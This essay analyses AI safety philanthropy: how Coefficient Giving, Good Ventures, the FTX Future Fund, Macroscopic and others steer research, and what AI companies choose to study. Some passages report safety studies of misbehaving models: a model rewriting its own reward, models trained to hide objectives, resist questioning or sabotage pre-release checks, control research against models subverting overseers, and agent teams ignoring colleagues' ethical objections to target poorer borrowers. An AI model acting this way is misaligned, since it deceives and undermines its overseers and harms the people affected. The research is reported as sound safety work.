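The index covers the organisations that choose grants, and would be different if it covered the donors whose money they spend. Coefficient Giving directs money from several donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year, across all its causes. Moskovitz also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, so some of his money is counted under funders that look like alternatives to his foundation.

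More funds don't always bring more independent opinions about what to support. Lightcone Commons lets donors split the cost of a project in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. If one donor is giving $10 million and another $5 million, they would pay $200,000 and $100,000 towards a $300,000 project they both want to support. Donors can choose grants themselves or defer to evaluators, who earn 2% of the money that donors allocate to them. Two donors who defer to the same evaluator are relying on one opinion. But the platform has at least fifteen evaluators, and they can recommend organisations that never applied.

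Funding concentration may fall further if new donors arrive. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked the next wave of money to the stock market listings of two AI companies. It is unclear whether those donors would back different subjects.

Critics of the field have also noticed how few people pay for it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture, has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. Fortune (2025) reported that she traced much of their money to a small circle of donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The donors include Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin (creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum) and Sam Bankman-Fried (founder of the failed exchange FTX). Weiss-Blatt put their combined spending on existential risk from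 AI at more than $1 billion.

That is well below Trace's $2.8 billion, but Trace covers hundreds of funders and nine more months, so the two numbers don't conflict. Weiss-Blatt and Manifund disagree more about what the money bought. She describes a network that campaigns for restrictions, while Manifund describes a field of research, policy and training. Tallinn openly supports efforts to restrict AI, which suggests that she is partly right.

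David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, went further and cited her work as evidence that public distrust of AI was manufactured. The size of the donations can't establish that. He would need to show that people would have trusted AI more without the donations, and telling steering from selection is difficult for the same reason.

Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding also depends on which foundations count as safety funders. Many large foundations pay for work on AI's present-day effects on jobs, rights and democracy, and several have joined a pool called Humanity AI, which Manifund's list doesn't include. Whether a grant counts as safety funding depends partly on its label. For example, through its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* grants, the Packard Foundation gave $450,000 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists discuss risks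 from AI, but it filed the latest $150,000 under a programme on just societies and democracy. Counting another $100 million of grants for work on present-day harms as safety funding in 2025 would have lowered Coefficient Giving's share from 72% to 61%.

### What the largest funder wants

Coefficient Giving sorts its AI work into three aims, the first of which is visibility, or finding out what AI systems can do. It paid for Cybench, a test of whether models can carry out cyberattacks, and for LAB-Bench, which evaluators use to assess biological risks. It also supports Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, and CSET at Georgetown.

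Its second aim is safeguards, for which it has funded Redwood Research's work on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to subvert their overseers. It has also paid for tools that check AI-written code, and for think-tank research on securing AI chips and protecting models from theft. Its third aim is capacity, meaning people and institutions, for which it has funded doctoral scholarships, BlueDot's courses, and MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors.

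These examples lean towards misalignment and misuse. Redwood's research addresses misalignment, while the two tests are mainly useful against misuse. None of the examples is about digital minds, gradual disempowerment or collusion between AI systems. Coefficient Giving may still fund work on these subjects, since it chose the examples to persuade other donors and probably picked successes that are easy to explain. Its spending on training is harder to assign to a threat model, because someone on a scholarship can study several.

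The foundation wants other donors to join it partly because it considers the field underfunded. It also thinks groups working on policy need varied support, since a European group is more credible if it has European donors, and a right-of-centre group if it has right-of-centre ones. Many organisations also want less than half of their money to come from any single source, so a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give one too.

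The other two reasons are more relevant to steering. Coefficient Giving sometimes finds projects it considers outstanding but Good Ventures chooses not to support, and it gives certain conservative groups working on AI policy as an example. It also says it can typically offer outside donors projects two to five times as cost-effective as those that barely qualify for Good Ventures' money. This estimate comes from a fundraising appeal, but if it is roughly right, the main donor's preferences leave some better projects short of money while weaker ones get funded.

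Coefficient Giving also admits that it was slow to act on its view that progress in AI had made technical safety research more worthwhile, and that it was "playing catch-up" in 2025. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of this research. The delay is a reasonable example of how a dominant funder can affect a subject without opposing it. Some technical projects probably had to wait or shrink, and a second funder with a different opinion kept others going.

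A shortage of staff limits the foundation as well. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over several years but have very few advisers to find projects. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Manifund counts 43 grantmaking staff on the foundation's AI-focused teams. A few dozen people therefore influence where most of the philanthropic money goes, and a subject none of them knows well is at a disadvantage however many donors there are.

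### How much published research does this money reach?

Acknowledgements in papers are another measure of a funder's reach. The three-conference count included a full-text search of about 2,300 safety papers for the names of safety organisations and funders, with a language model checking each match. The search found 120 papers that credited Coefficient Giving under its old name, Open Philanthropy. The Long-Term Future Fund, the next most credited philanthropic funder, appeared in the acknowledgements of ten papers, and the Future of Life Institute in eight.

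Among philanthropists, Open Philanthropy has an even larger share of the acknowledgements than of the money. But 120 is only about 5% of the papers that the compilers checked. Universities, companies and public agencies also pay for research, and many safety researchers may never have applied to a safety foundation, so a funder that provides most of the philanthropic money can still reach only a small part of the field.

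The share of safety papers connected to a safety organisation or funder on the compilers' list fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954, or 16%, in 2026. The number of connected papers rose thirtyfold over the same period.

Much of Coefficient Giving's money also went to work that was unlikely to produce a conference paper. A course for beginners, a policy report and a public database may all influence AI safety without appearing at a machine learning conference. Coefficient Giving also supports Redwood's work on control, and researchers publish most control research outside these conferences, as the previous counts showed.

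The 5% figure is probably too low, because acknowledgements miss indirect support. The compilers looked only at the first part of each paper's acknowledgements, and a researcher on a fellowship may thank the programme without mentioning the foundation behind it. MATS, which Open Philanthropy supported, was the leading organisation on 48 of the papers. Even if Open Philanthropy had funded all 48 without being credited on any of them, its share would rise only to about 7%. Other grantees would add more, but only about 600 papers, roughly a quarter of the total, have a verified connection to any organisation or funder on the list, including the AI companies.

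A funder can still influence papers that it didn't pay for. Coefficient Giving has supported both the Cybench test and BlueDot's courses, but a researcher who builds on Cybench or takes up a subject after a BlueDot course has no reason to acknowledge it. An acknowledgment doesn't prove influence either, since the researchers behind some of the 120 papers may have studied the same subjects without the funding.

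Papers also appear long after the grants that pay for them. Coefficient Giving committed about as much in August 2026 as in the whole of 2025, and almost none of the research funded that month can have been presented at a conference yet. The acknowledgements therefore reflect a time when the foundation was spending far less than it is now.

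## What happens to a subject when a large funder enters or leaves?

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, withdrew from several subjects and declined to enter others. It put the cuts at less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. It planned to keep increasing its giving elsewhere, but by default it wouldn't take on new causes in the near term. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore digital minds, meaning AI systems that may have interests of their own. Good Ventures turned the subject down, which makes this an unusually clear case of a donor overruling its own specialists.

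### Digital minds

Good Ventures attributed the decision to its leaders' limited attention. It had added many new areas within a couple of years, each of which took up their time, and it said this had "stretched us too thin". It now wanted fewer strategies, ones its leaders felt more committed to. It told the grantees who were losing funding that the decision did not reflect the value of their work, and it acknowledged that it was very likely leaving good opportunities unfunded.

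Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, apologised to those grantees and asked donors interested in digital minds to get in touch. He also warned that his staff would need a stronger case for any grant that might take up much of Good Ventures' attention. This probably affected other subjects besides the excluded ones, since a grantmaker with an unusual proposal now had to consider how much explaining it would require.

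Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the LessWrong website, suspected that limited capacity was a euphemism. He guessed that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz either didn't value these subjects or disliked what they did to the couple's reputation. Moskovitz replied that he thought all of them valuable in expectation, but that they caused him stress and used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money. He worried that research on digital minds would encourage people to think AI safety was about conscious machines turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films. He later took that reply back because he felt readers had misunderstood it. He said he did care morally about digital minds, and hoped another donor would pay for the research and explain it.

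Moskovitz had once suggested giving a lump sum to an independent grantmaker, so that someone else would answer for the unusual grants. His team told him that critics would still hold him responsible, and the team had some reason to think so. In 2019 he and Tuna had funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco, and people there blamed them for Boudin even though Moskovitz hadn't voted for him.

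Habryka thought the policy would do more harm than Moskovitz expected. He argued that strange questions had attracted other wealthy donors to the field, including Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, and that researchers would now avoid conclusions that could cost them their funding. Moskovitz doubted the claim about donors. He said he hadn't meant to discourage anyone and would try to limit the effect.

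People also disagreed about whether research on AI suffering could wait until more capable AI systems were available to help with it. Some thought it could. Others answered that by then society might be changing very fast and huge numbers of digital minds might already exist.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, lost funding in several areas. In the previous 18 months, Good Ventures had supported much of its work, including studies of the welfare of shrimp and farmed insects. Another donor, the Navigation Fund, agreed to fund the insect research through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. By one estimate, which its author called speculative, Rethink Priorities also lost significant funding for research on digital sentience. It raised some replacement money but secured no long-term commitments.

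The subject grew elsewhere while Good Ventures stayed out. In October 2023 Joel Becker, a part-time grantmaker on the Manifund platform, had given the philosopher Rob Long $7,200 to spend five weeks researching AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. About a year later Long founded Eleos AI, a research organisation for AI welfare. According to Manifund, Eleos has raised more than $2 million from funders such as Macroscopic and Longview. It also carried out the first welfare evaluations that an AI company officially commissioned for its leading models, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

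On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would consider grants for work on digital minds after all. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, case by case. Open Philanthropy hadn't decided which team would handle digital minds or whether to invite applications. It didn't consider the change very large, because by then it was working with more donors who could pay for what Good Ventures refused to fund.

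Open Philanthropy's refusal to fund work on AI welfare lasted about 16 months. Its effect is hard to see in publications because the big machine learning conferences accept almost nothing on the subject. Eleos shows that the subject could survive without its largest potential funder, but we can't tell from this how many other people would have taken it up if Open Philanthropy's staff had been free to fund them.

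Moskovitz and Habryka did agree that the field needed more donors. Habryka had spent years on projects to attract them, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him. Two years after their argument, Moskovitz joined Tallinn in paying for that fund's grants.

### The FTX Future Fund

When Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX started giving on a large scale, Moskovitz felt that the field was moving towards having many large donors. After FTX failed, he again became preoccupied with the lack of other large donors.

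The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and hoped to give away at least $100 million that year. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments, worth $132 million. AI safety and pandemic prevention were among its main interests. It moved quickly partly through regranting, which meant giving many outside people budgets and letting them choose the grants. In September it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views on the future of AI.

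FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably couldn't honour many of the grants it had promised. Grantees who had hired people based on those promises had to find the money elsewhere. Those who had already been paid risked losing the money, because the people winding up the company tried to recover it. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of several effective altruist organisations, agreed to return about $27 million.

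Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost FTX funding to apply to it, but it also raised its standard for new grants because the field had much less money than expected. Some grantees kept operating, including the Center for AI Safety, which had received $6.5 million from FTX in 2022. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed.

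The fund had backed many subjects at once, so its collapse probably changed the total amount of research more than the balance between threat models. The damage to careers lasted longer. While money seemed plentiful, some people in effective altruism had discouraged others from earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate). By 2024 at least one of them regretted giving that advice, and others worried that training programmes were producing more AI safety researchers than the remaining donors could support.

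Regranting outlived the fund. Manifund began its own programme in 2023, which paid for Long's five weeks.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation

Unlike the FTX Future Fund, which spread its money over many subjects for less than a year, the donor behind the Cooperative AI Foundation picked one subject and stayed with it. In May 2021 a commentary in *Nature* announced the new charity, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit, committed $15 million to it. The charity was set up to support research on the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI, which roughly means how well AI systems can reach and keep arrangements that benefit everyone involved.

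The donor has since changed its name twice. EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, a reference entry on an effective altruism website, dates the donor's founding to 2019 and its first name change to July 2022, when it had assets of around $200 million. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures, and the Cooperative AI Foundation credits the $15 million to it by that name. In September 2021, the donor also promised Carnegie Mellon University $3 million to help set up a laboratory for cooperative AI under Vincent Conitzer.

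In 2021 the donor said only that it wanted to improve the quality of life of future generations. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* gives a more specific aim, reducing existential risks from conflict, with cooperative AI as one of the means. Macroscopic has also funded the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group concerned with s-risks. It seems to have come to multi-agent safety because it worried about what powerful AI systems in conflict might do to one another and to everyone else.

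The idea of cooperative AI predated the funding. Allan Dafoe, who had called for more attention to structural risk in 2019, published a list of open problems in cooperative AI with several colleagues in December 2020. He then became a prospective trustee of the foundation, along with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Dario Amodei, who was just starting Anthropic. The donor also invested in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds. So the $15 million went to people who already thought the subject mattered, several of whom had influence at AI companies.

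The donation gave them an institution that could make grants and define the subject for newcomers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which described the German petrol stations, was the foundation's first technical report. It covers AI systems that fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude. Collusion is an awkward topic for a charity that wants AI systems to cooperate better, because the skills that help them cooperate could also help them conspire against their users. By including collusion, the foundation made room in the subject for people like Ana.

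It is harder to say how much research the money produced. The 45 papers on multi-agent safety at the three big conferences probably date mostly from 2025 and 2026, like safety papers in general. That is at least four years after the foundation's announcement. Companies were also putting AI agents on the market in those years, so researchers would have had reason to study groups of agents even without the foundation. *Worse Together*, the November 2026 study of teams of agents, came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme.

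The foundation's later partners are better evidence of its influence. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* invited researchers worldwide to work on the risks of large numbers of interacting agents built and deployed by different people. ARIA is a British public research agency, and Google's charitable arm also supported the call. Independent and academic researchers could apply for up to $300,000 or, in a higher tier, up to $1 million. The $10 million could fund 33 projects at the lower maximum or ten at the higher one.

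Google DeepMind was willing to help pay outsiders to study a danger that its own safety team had mostly set aside. Dafoe worked there by then, and his interest in the subject may have contributed to that decision.

### Timaeus and Resolution

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) made its largest AI safety grant to an organisation that was about a month old. Resolution launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, and in July it announced $160 million from the foundation. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), this was around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it began as a non-profit. It is nearly as much as Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in all of 2024.

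Timaeus, now part of Resolution, began in 2023 as a six-month project. Jesse Hoogland and a few colleagues wanted to use singular learning theory to study how a model's internal structure develops during training. This branch of mathematics may help explain how training data and a model's design determine what the model does in new situations. Four of Manifund's regrantors gave the group its first funding, and it launched that October. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) traces the grants that followed.

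| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Manifund's regrantors | Timaeus | $143,000 |
| Autumn 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Timaeus | $455,000 |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | Timaeus | $2 million and $1.5 million |
| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Resolution, which Timaeus had joined | $160 million |

The smaller of the 2025 sums may combine two grants, since Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* lists two totalling $1,557,000 in January 2025. Timaeus had grown from four people to eight by then, and it had about $2.5 million to spend that year.

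Manifund argues that the first grant may have been the best in AI safety that year. It treats the early donations as if they had bought shares in Timaeus, and credits Timaeus with a fifth of Resolution's grant, or $32 million. Dividing this by the roughly $600,000 that Timaeus raised in 2023 gives a 53-fold return. By this calculation, the original $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on all its regranting.

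The calculation shows that the regrantors were good at spotting a project that other funders would later want to support. It doesn't measure the value of the research, and its result would be the same if another funder had been ready to pay in September 2023. Hoogland makes the more modest and more useful claim that Manifund's money let the group start months earlier than it otherwise would have. Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?* adds that an early grant can act as a signal to other funders. If so, the $143,000 may have mattered most by making Timaeus look like a safe choice to funders with larger budgets.

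Coefficient Giving gave so much at once partly because it thinks AI that transforms society could arrive within a few years. It also expects a wave of new donors, and wants organisations to be big enough to use those donors' money well. To move faster, it has cut the number of people who must approve a typical grant to two, including the grantmaker who investigated it. It recently approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to interest top mathematicians in AI safety.

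Resolution's $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving took six weeks. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is up front and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported an initial fundraising target of $100 million to $150 million, so Coefficient Giving offered more than the founders had set out to raise. It is Resolution's only funder for now.

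Resolution's founders want to change how researchers become confident that an AI system is safe. Companies mostly test a model, find what goes wrong and fix it. The founders object that this gives little idea of when the fixes will fail, especially on long real-world tasks that nobody can fully rehearse. They want theoretical reasons to expect good behaviour on those tasks too. One example is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough training and data. Nobody has such a proof for the neural networks that companies use. The founders hope to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can.

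It plans to combine several areas of theory, because a result in one may be useless without a result in another. In debate, for instance, AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge a question too hard to check directly. Game theorists might show that honest argument is the best strategy for both systems, but that would help little if ordinary training never led the systems to that strategy. Learning theory is needed to study whether it would.

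All of this work addresses misalignment. Resolution's founders complain that safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches. Their grant should make misalignment research more varied, but it does much less to broaden the range of threat models studied. Some of their work on game theory might help with multi-agent safety, but nothing in their plans concerns digital minds or the concentration of power.

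Theoretical alignment already had a public funder. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and the project's funding had reached £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 grants. Three of Resolution's seven founders came from the team that ran the project, including Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and the other four came from Timaeus.

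Irving had decided to leave before Resolution announced the grant. He explained in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a non-profit for alignment research. When he left Google DeepMind for the institute, he had believed that most of the safety research he cared about fitted better inside an AI company. He now calls that a "bad take" and blames groupthink, among other things, for the narrow range of strategies that companies pursue. Working at a government institute changed his mind, and Coefficient Giving's money then let him act on his new view at a much larger scale.

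Resolution has also taken on a group of theorists who work on agent foundations. Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant worked on the subject at MIRI, one of the field's first institutes, and will continue in the same spirit with Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists projects on how minds form concepts, on trust and on better foundations for game theory. He says the work probably won't be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he considers slowing the race towards it a higher priority. He also worried that Resolution's plan to automate research might help to make AI more capable, but his team joined anyway, partly to find out whether AI could speed up the team's work. Gillen kept the same research interests after the grant changed his employer and perhaps his tools.

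### New subjects or new employers?

None of these donors created a subject from nothing. Macroscopic came closest, because multi-agent safety now has its own foundation and other funders have joined it, but Dafoe and his colleagues had described the problems before the money came. Coefficient Giving has enlarged the budget for theoretical alignment, though it is too early to tell how much extra research that will buy.

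How badly a subject needs a large funder seems to depend on what the research costs. Long could work on AI consciousness for five weeks on $7,200, and a few smaller donors were enough to support Eleos. Good Ventures probably slowed research on digital minds by refusing to fund it, but couldn't stop it. Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, a lot of computing power, and security good enough for AI companies to trust it with their newest models. Without Coefficient Giving's money, Resolution's founders could still have done theory, but probably with a much smaller team.

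Most of the people Resolution has announced so far were already working on alignment elsewhere. When a researcher moves from one safety organisation to another, the field gains only if the new job makes them more productive or someone good takes the old one. In his farewell, Irving invited an experienced research director to apply for his post in London. The field's gain is clearer when Resolution hires someone who would otherwise have worked on an AI company's products. Resolution pays well above what universities and non-profits usually offer, but it can't match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff.

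More money will make the subject grow in the long run only if new people enter it. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that its own recruiting may make the shortage worse for others. It doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, although Gillen's team hopes to take interns and junior researchers later. The grant also includes a small budget to fund outside researchers. A graduate who wants to work on alignment theory this year would probably have to start elsewhere, with a supervisor whom Resolution might also be trying to hire.

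## What do AI companies choose to study?

AI companies can start safety research without a grantmaker's approval because they pay for it themselves and run it on their own models. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and preprints whose first author worked at one of the three, then assigned each paper to a single research agenda. They also predicted how the companies' interest in each agenda would change. They wanted to help other funders avoid duplicating the companies' work.

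| Research agenda | Papers | Share | Predicted company interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | No large fall |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | No large fall |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Little growth |
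| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | Some growth |
| Model organisms | 1 | 1% | Little growth |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Little growth |
| Control | 0 | 0% | Some growth, if outsiders showed that it worked |

Enhancing human feedback means finding better ways to train models on people's judgements, including judgements of answers they struggle to check. Safety by design means building AI so that there are strong theoretical reasons to expect it to be safe, usually by moving away from deep learning, the method behind today's models. Unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model.

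The small numbers are less exact than they look. In one Anthropic experiment, a model learnt to rewrite its own reward. Delaney and his colleagues discussed it under power-seeking, although they noted that it overlapped with model organisms. Their search also missed Melting Pot, a set of tests that DeepMind built to see how well agents cooperate, partly because the title contained none of their keywords. DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, though it didn't describe its work as safety.

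### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Since companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each agenda. They considered three incentives. Safety research can improve a company's reputation, which helps it attract customers and staff and makes a scandal less likely. It can help the company comply with regulation or prepare for rules it expects. It can also make its products more useful. They left out the values of founders and employees because they couldn't tell which agendas a sincere wish to prevent disaster would favour.

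All three incentives favor work on human feedback. Its best-known technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people prefer. A chatbot trained this way is less likely to insult a customer or to give advice on committing crimes, which a law might forbid. Above all, it is much better at working out what a user wants, so companies would pay for the technique even if nobody worried about safety. The same agenda includes debate between AI systems, which in 2024 was years from improving any product. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer the parts that would be useful sooner.

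AI companies have little commercial incentive to study model organisms, which are models deliberately given a harmful trait such as deceptiveness. Customers seldom care about these experiments, and news of one might frighten them. Evidence that models can deceive might also encourage governments to regulate. If a company has itself shown how its products could be dangerous, a court may be more likely to find it negligent when one of them causes harm. Model organisms are also usually simpler than the best models, so a company learns little from them about improving its products.

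The scheme explains interpretability less well. Regulators may one day demand explanations of AI decisions, and impressive research helps companies hire, but customers hardly notice interpretability work and its commercial benefits are indirect. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues suggested that its values and history might explain this better than incentives shared by all companies.

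### What happened to the neglected agendas

The study predicted that companies would still have little reason to pursue model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, and that these agendas might progress slowly without outside funding. Two more years of publications are now available to test this prediction.

The prediction was wrong about model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a bad trait. Anthropic's alignment blog has 56 entries from January 2025 to July 2026, and the summaries of at least seven describe experiments on such models. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of human auditors to find it, and three succeeded. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the idea to dozens of models with different hidden behaviours, so that researchers could compare auditing tools. It trained the models to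 resist direct questioning, since a model that reveals its behaviour when asked would make the test too easy. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI similarly trained versions of GPT-4o to become misaligned, looked for the internal features responsible, and then trained the models back towards good behaviour.

Blog posts are easier to publish than papers, so seven posts in 19 months can't be compared directly with one paper in 31 months. But the companies were clearly interested in the agenda. Delaney and colleagues had acknowledged that Anthropic, which pioneered it, might keep pursuing it against its commercial interests, but OpenAI's interest is harder to explain that way.

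The study may have misjudged companies' incentives. It treated publicity about deceptive models mainly as a drawback, but a company that wants governments to take misalignment seriously would welcome some of that publicity. Model organisms also turned out to be useful for testing audits, so a company that has to show its audits work has a reason to build them. In January 2026, Anthropic reported using models trained to sabotage the company to find out whether its pre-release checks would catch them.

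The record on multi-agent safety is mixed. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, criticized safety research for concentrating on individual systems. It argued that human-level general ability might first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, even if no single agent had it. The paper proposed testing such agents in enclosed virtual economies with market rules, reputations and audits. Eight months earlier, one of its authors, Sébastien Krier, had co-written the DeepMind paper that left structural risks out of scope.

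In an experiment published on Anthropic's blog in April 2026, Shen, Zhu and colleagues gave 12 business tasks both to single AI agents and to teams of them (*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*). Ten tasks came from real cases in which an American regulator had punished a company. In one task, a bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans, and its most profitable loans were to poorer customers at higher rates. A single agent using Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target those customers and suggested programmes to improve their finances. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. A team of agents using the same model proposed finding borrowers in low-income areas and automatically offering to refinance their loans. The team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

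Each agent tended to concentrate on its own part of the job. Some ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, or left those colleagues out of later conversations. The gap between teams and single agents was much smaller with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, so companies may be able to reduce the problem through ordinary training. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) builds on this experiment and compares the agents to bystanders who each assume somebody else will help. It suggests giving one agent authority over the outcome.

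Only one of the 56 entries on Anthropic's blog is about teams of agents, so the agenda is still small there. The reasons Delaney and colleagues gave for the neglect of multi-agent research apply better to some kinds of it than to others. They pointed out that when systems from several developers interact badly, it may be unclear whom to blame, and competitors might struggle to work together on a remedy, partly because of antitrust law. Both problems arise for Ana, who wants to study collusion between rival firms' agents, but not when a company sells a team of its own agents to one client, as in the loan experiment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that developers don't currently train language-model agents to deal with competing or hostile agents. Older research on simpler systems offers ways of making agents cooperate more reliably, but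 nobody has yet applied these to the most advanced models.

The prediction held up best for safety by design. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the guide to the field's research agendas, lists about 800 outputs from the whole field, and only 13 are under a similar heading. The nearest thing to it at a company may be MONA, a training method that Google DeepMind (2025) presented as a way of designing systems that are easier to understand. It trains a system to look only one step ahead, while an overseer approves steps that seem likely to help in the long run. Training therefore doesn't reward elaborate tricks that pay off several steps later. But MONA still trains ordinary deep learning models, as do Anthropic's experiments with keeping dangerous knowledge in separate parts of a model that people can switch off.

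Delaney and colleagues were also right about control. They counted no company papers on it but expected companies to take it up if outsiders showed it was promising. Redwood Research developed much of the early work, partly with funding from Coefficient Giving, and by 2026 Google DeepMind had published a plan for control and was building monitoring into the agents its staff use. Philanthropic money may have steered company research here, though companies whose agents were becoming more capable would have needed some form of monitoring anyway.

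### Harm after release

All 11 of these agendas deal with how companies build and test models. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked instead at research on AI products once people are using them. They began with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They then used a keyword search and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers about safety and reliability, which they defined broadly enough to include bias, privacy and the effects of products on their users.

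Company research increasingly focused on model alignment and on testing and evaluation, mostly before models were released. In a closer review by language models, only about 15% to 35% of the papers on testing dealt substantially with systems in use. Attention to bias had fallen at the companies, and research on ethics and bias now came almost entirely from universities. Company choices matter beyond the companies because other researchers read their papers so much. Company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers.

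Strauss and colleagues then searched for papers on risky uses and business liabilities, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and factual errors. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' employers, so a paper with half its authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI. The companies had 67 such papers out of 1,527 (4%), and the universities had 217 out of 3,578 (6%). These are shares of all generative AI papers, including papers on how to make models more capable, so they don't measure how much of the companies' safety research deals with these topics.

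Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for much of the neglect. A company that studies how its chatbot misleads people may produce evidence for a lawsuit against itself. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion from their figures.

 The 2026 article argues that such work will always struggle, inside a company, to compete with projects that more obviously make money.

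The comparison with universities supports this only weakly. Universities have no chatbot to protect, yet 94% of their papers also had nothing to do with these subjects, so something other than a fear of lawsuits must be keeping academics away. Strauss and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that a concern with existential risk spread from the companies to universities through centres such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Academics may also find these subjects hard to publish on, or study them under keywords that the search didn't cover.

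Misinformation and medicine each accounted for about 1.5% of the university papers but only 0.5% to 0.6% of the company papers. Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour made up about 0.4% of both. Accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, had twice as large a share of the company papers as of the university papers. Without it, the totals would be about 3% for companies and 5% for universities. This pattern is consistent with companies studying the faults that make a product worse and not the harms that fall on other people. But the companies published only eight papers on misinformation and nine on medicine, so the pattern rests on small numbers.

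The small gap doesn't rule out commercial influence either, because companies can hold back academic research as well as their own. Only they have the records of what users ask, how models respond and what goes wrong. If they keep these records private to avoid lawsuits, that lowers the university figure too and keeps the gap small. A better test would be whether academics study these subjects once they have the data.

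AI companies publish some research on how their products affect people. Anthropic's research page lists 25 posts by its societal impacts team and 26 by its economics team, alongside 51 on alignment, 38 by the team that stress-tests its models, and 35 on interpretability. Google DeepMind has added harmful manipulation to the severe risks it checks for. Neither company's list shows how much effort it put into each subject.

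### Research that companies don't publish

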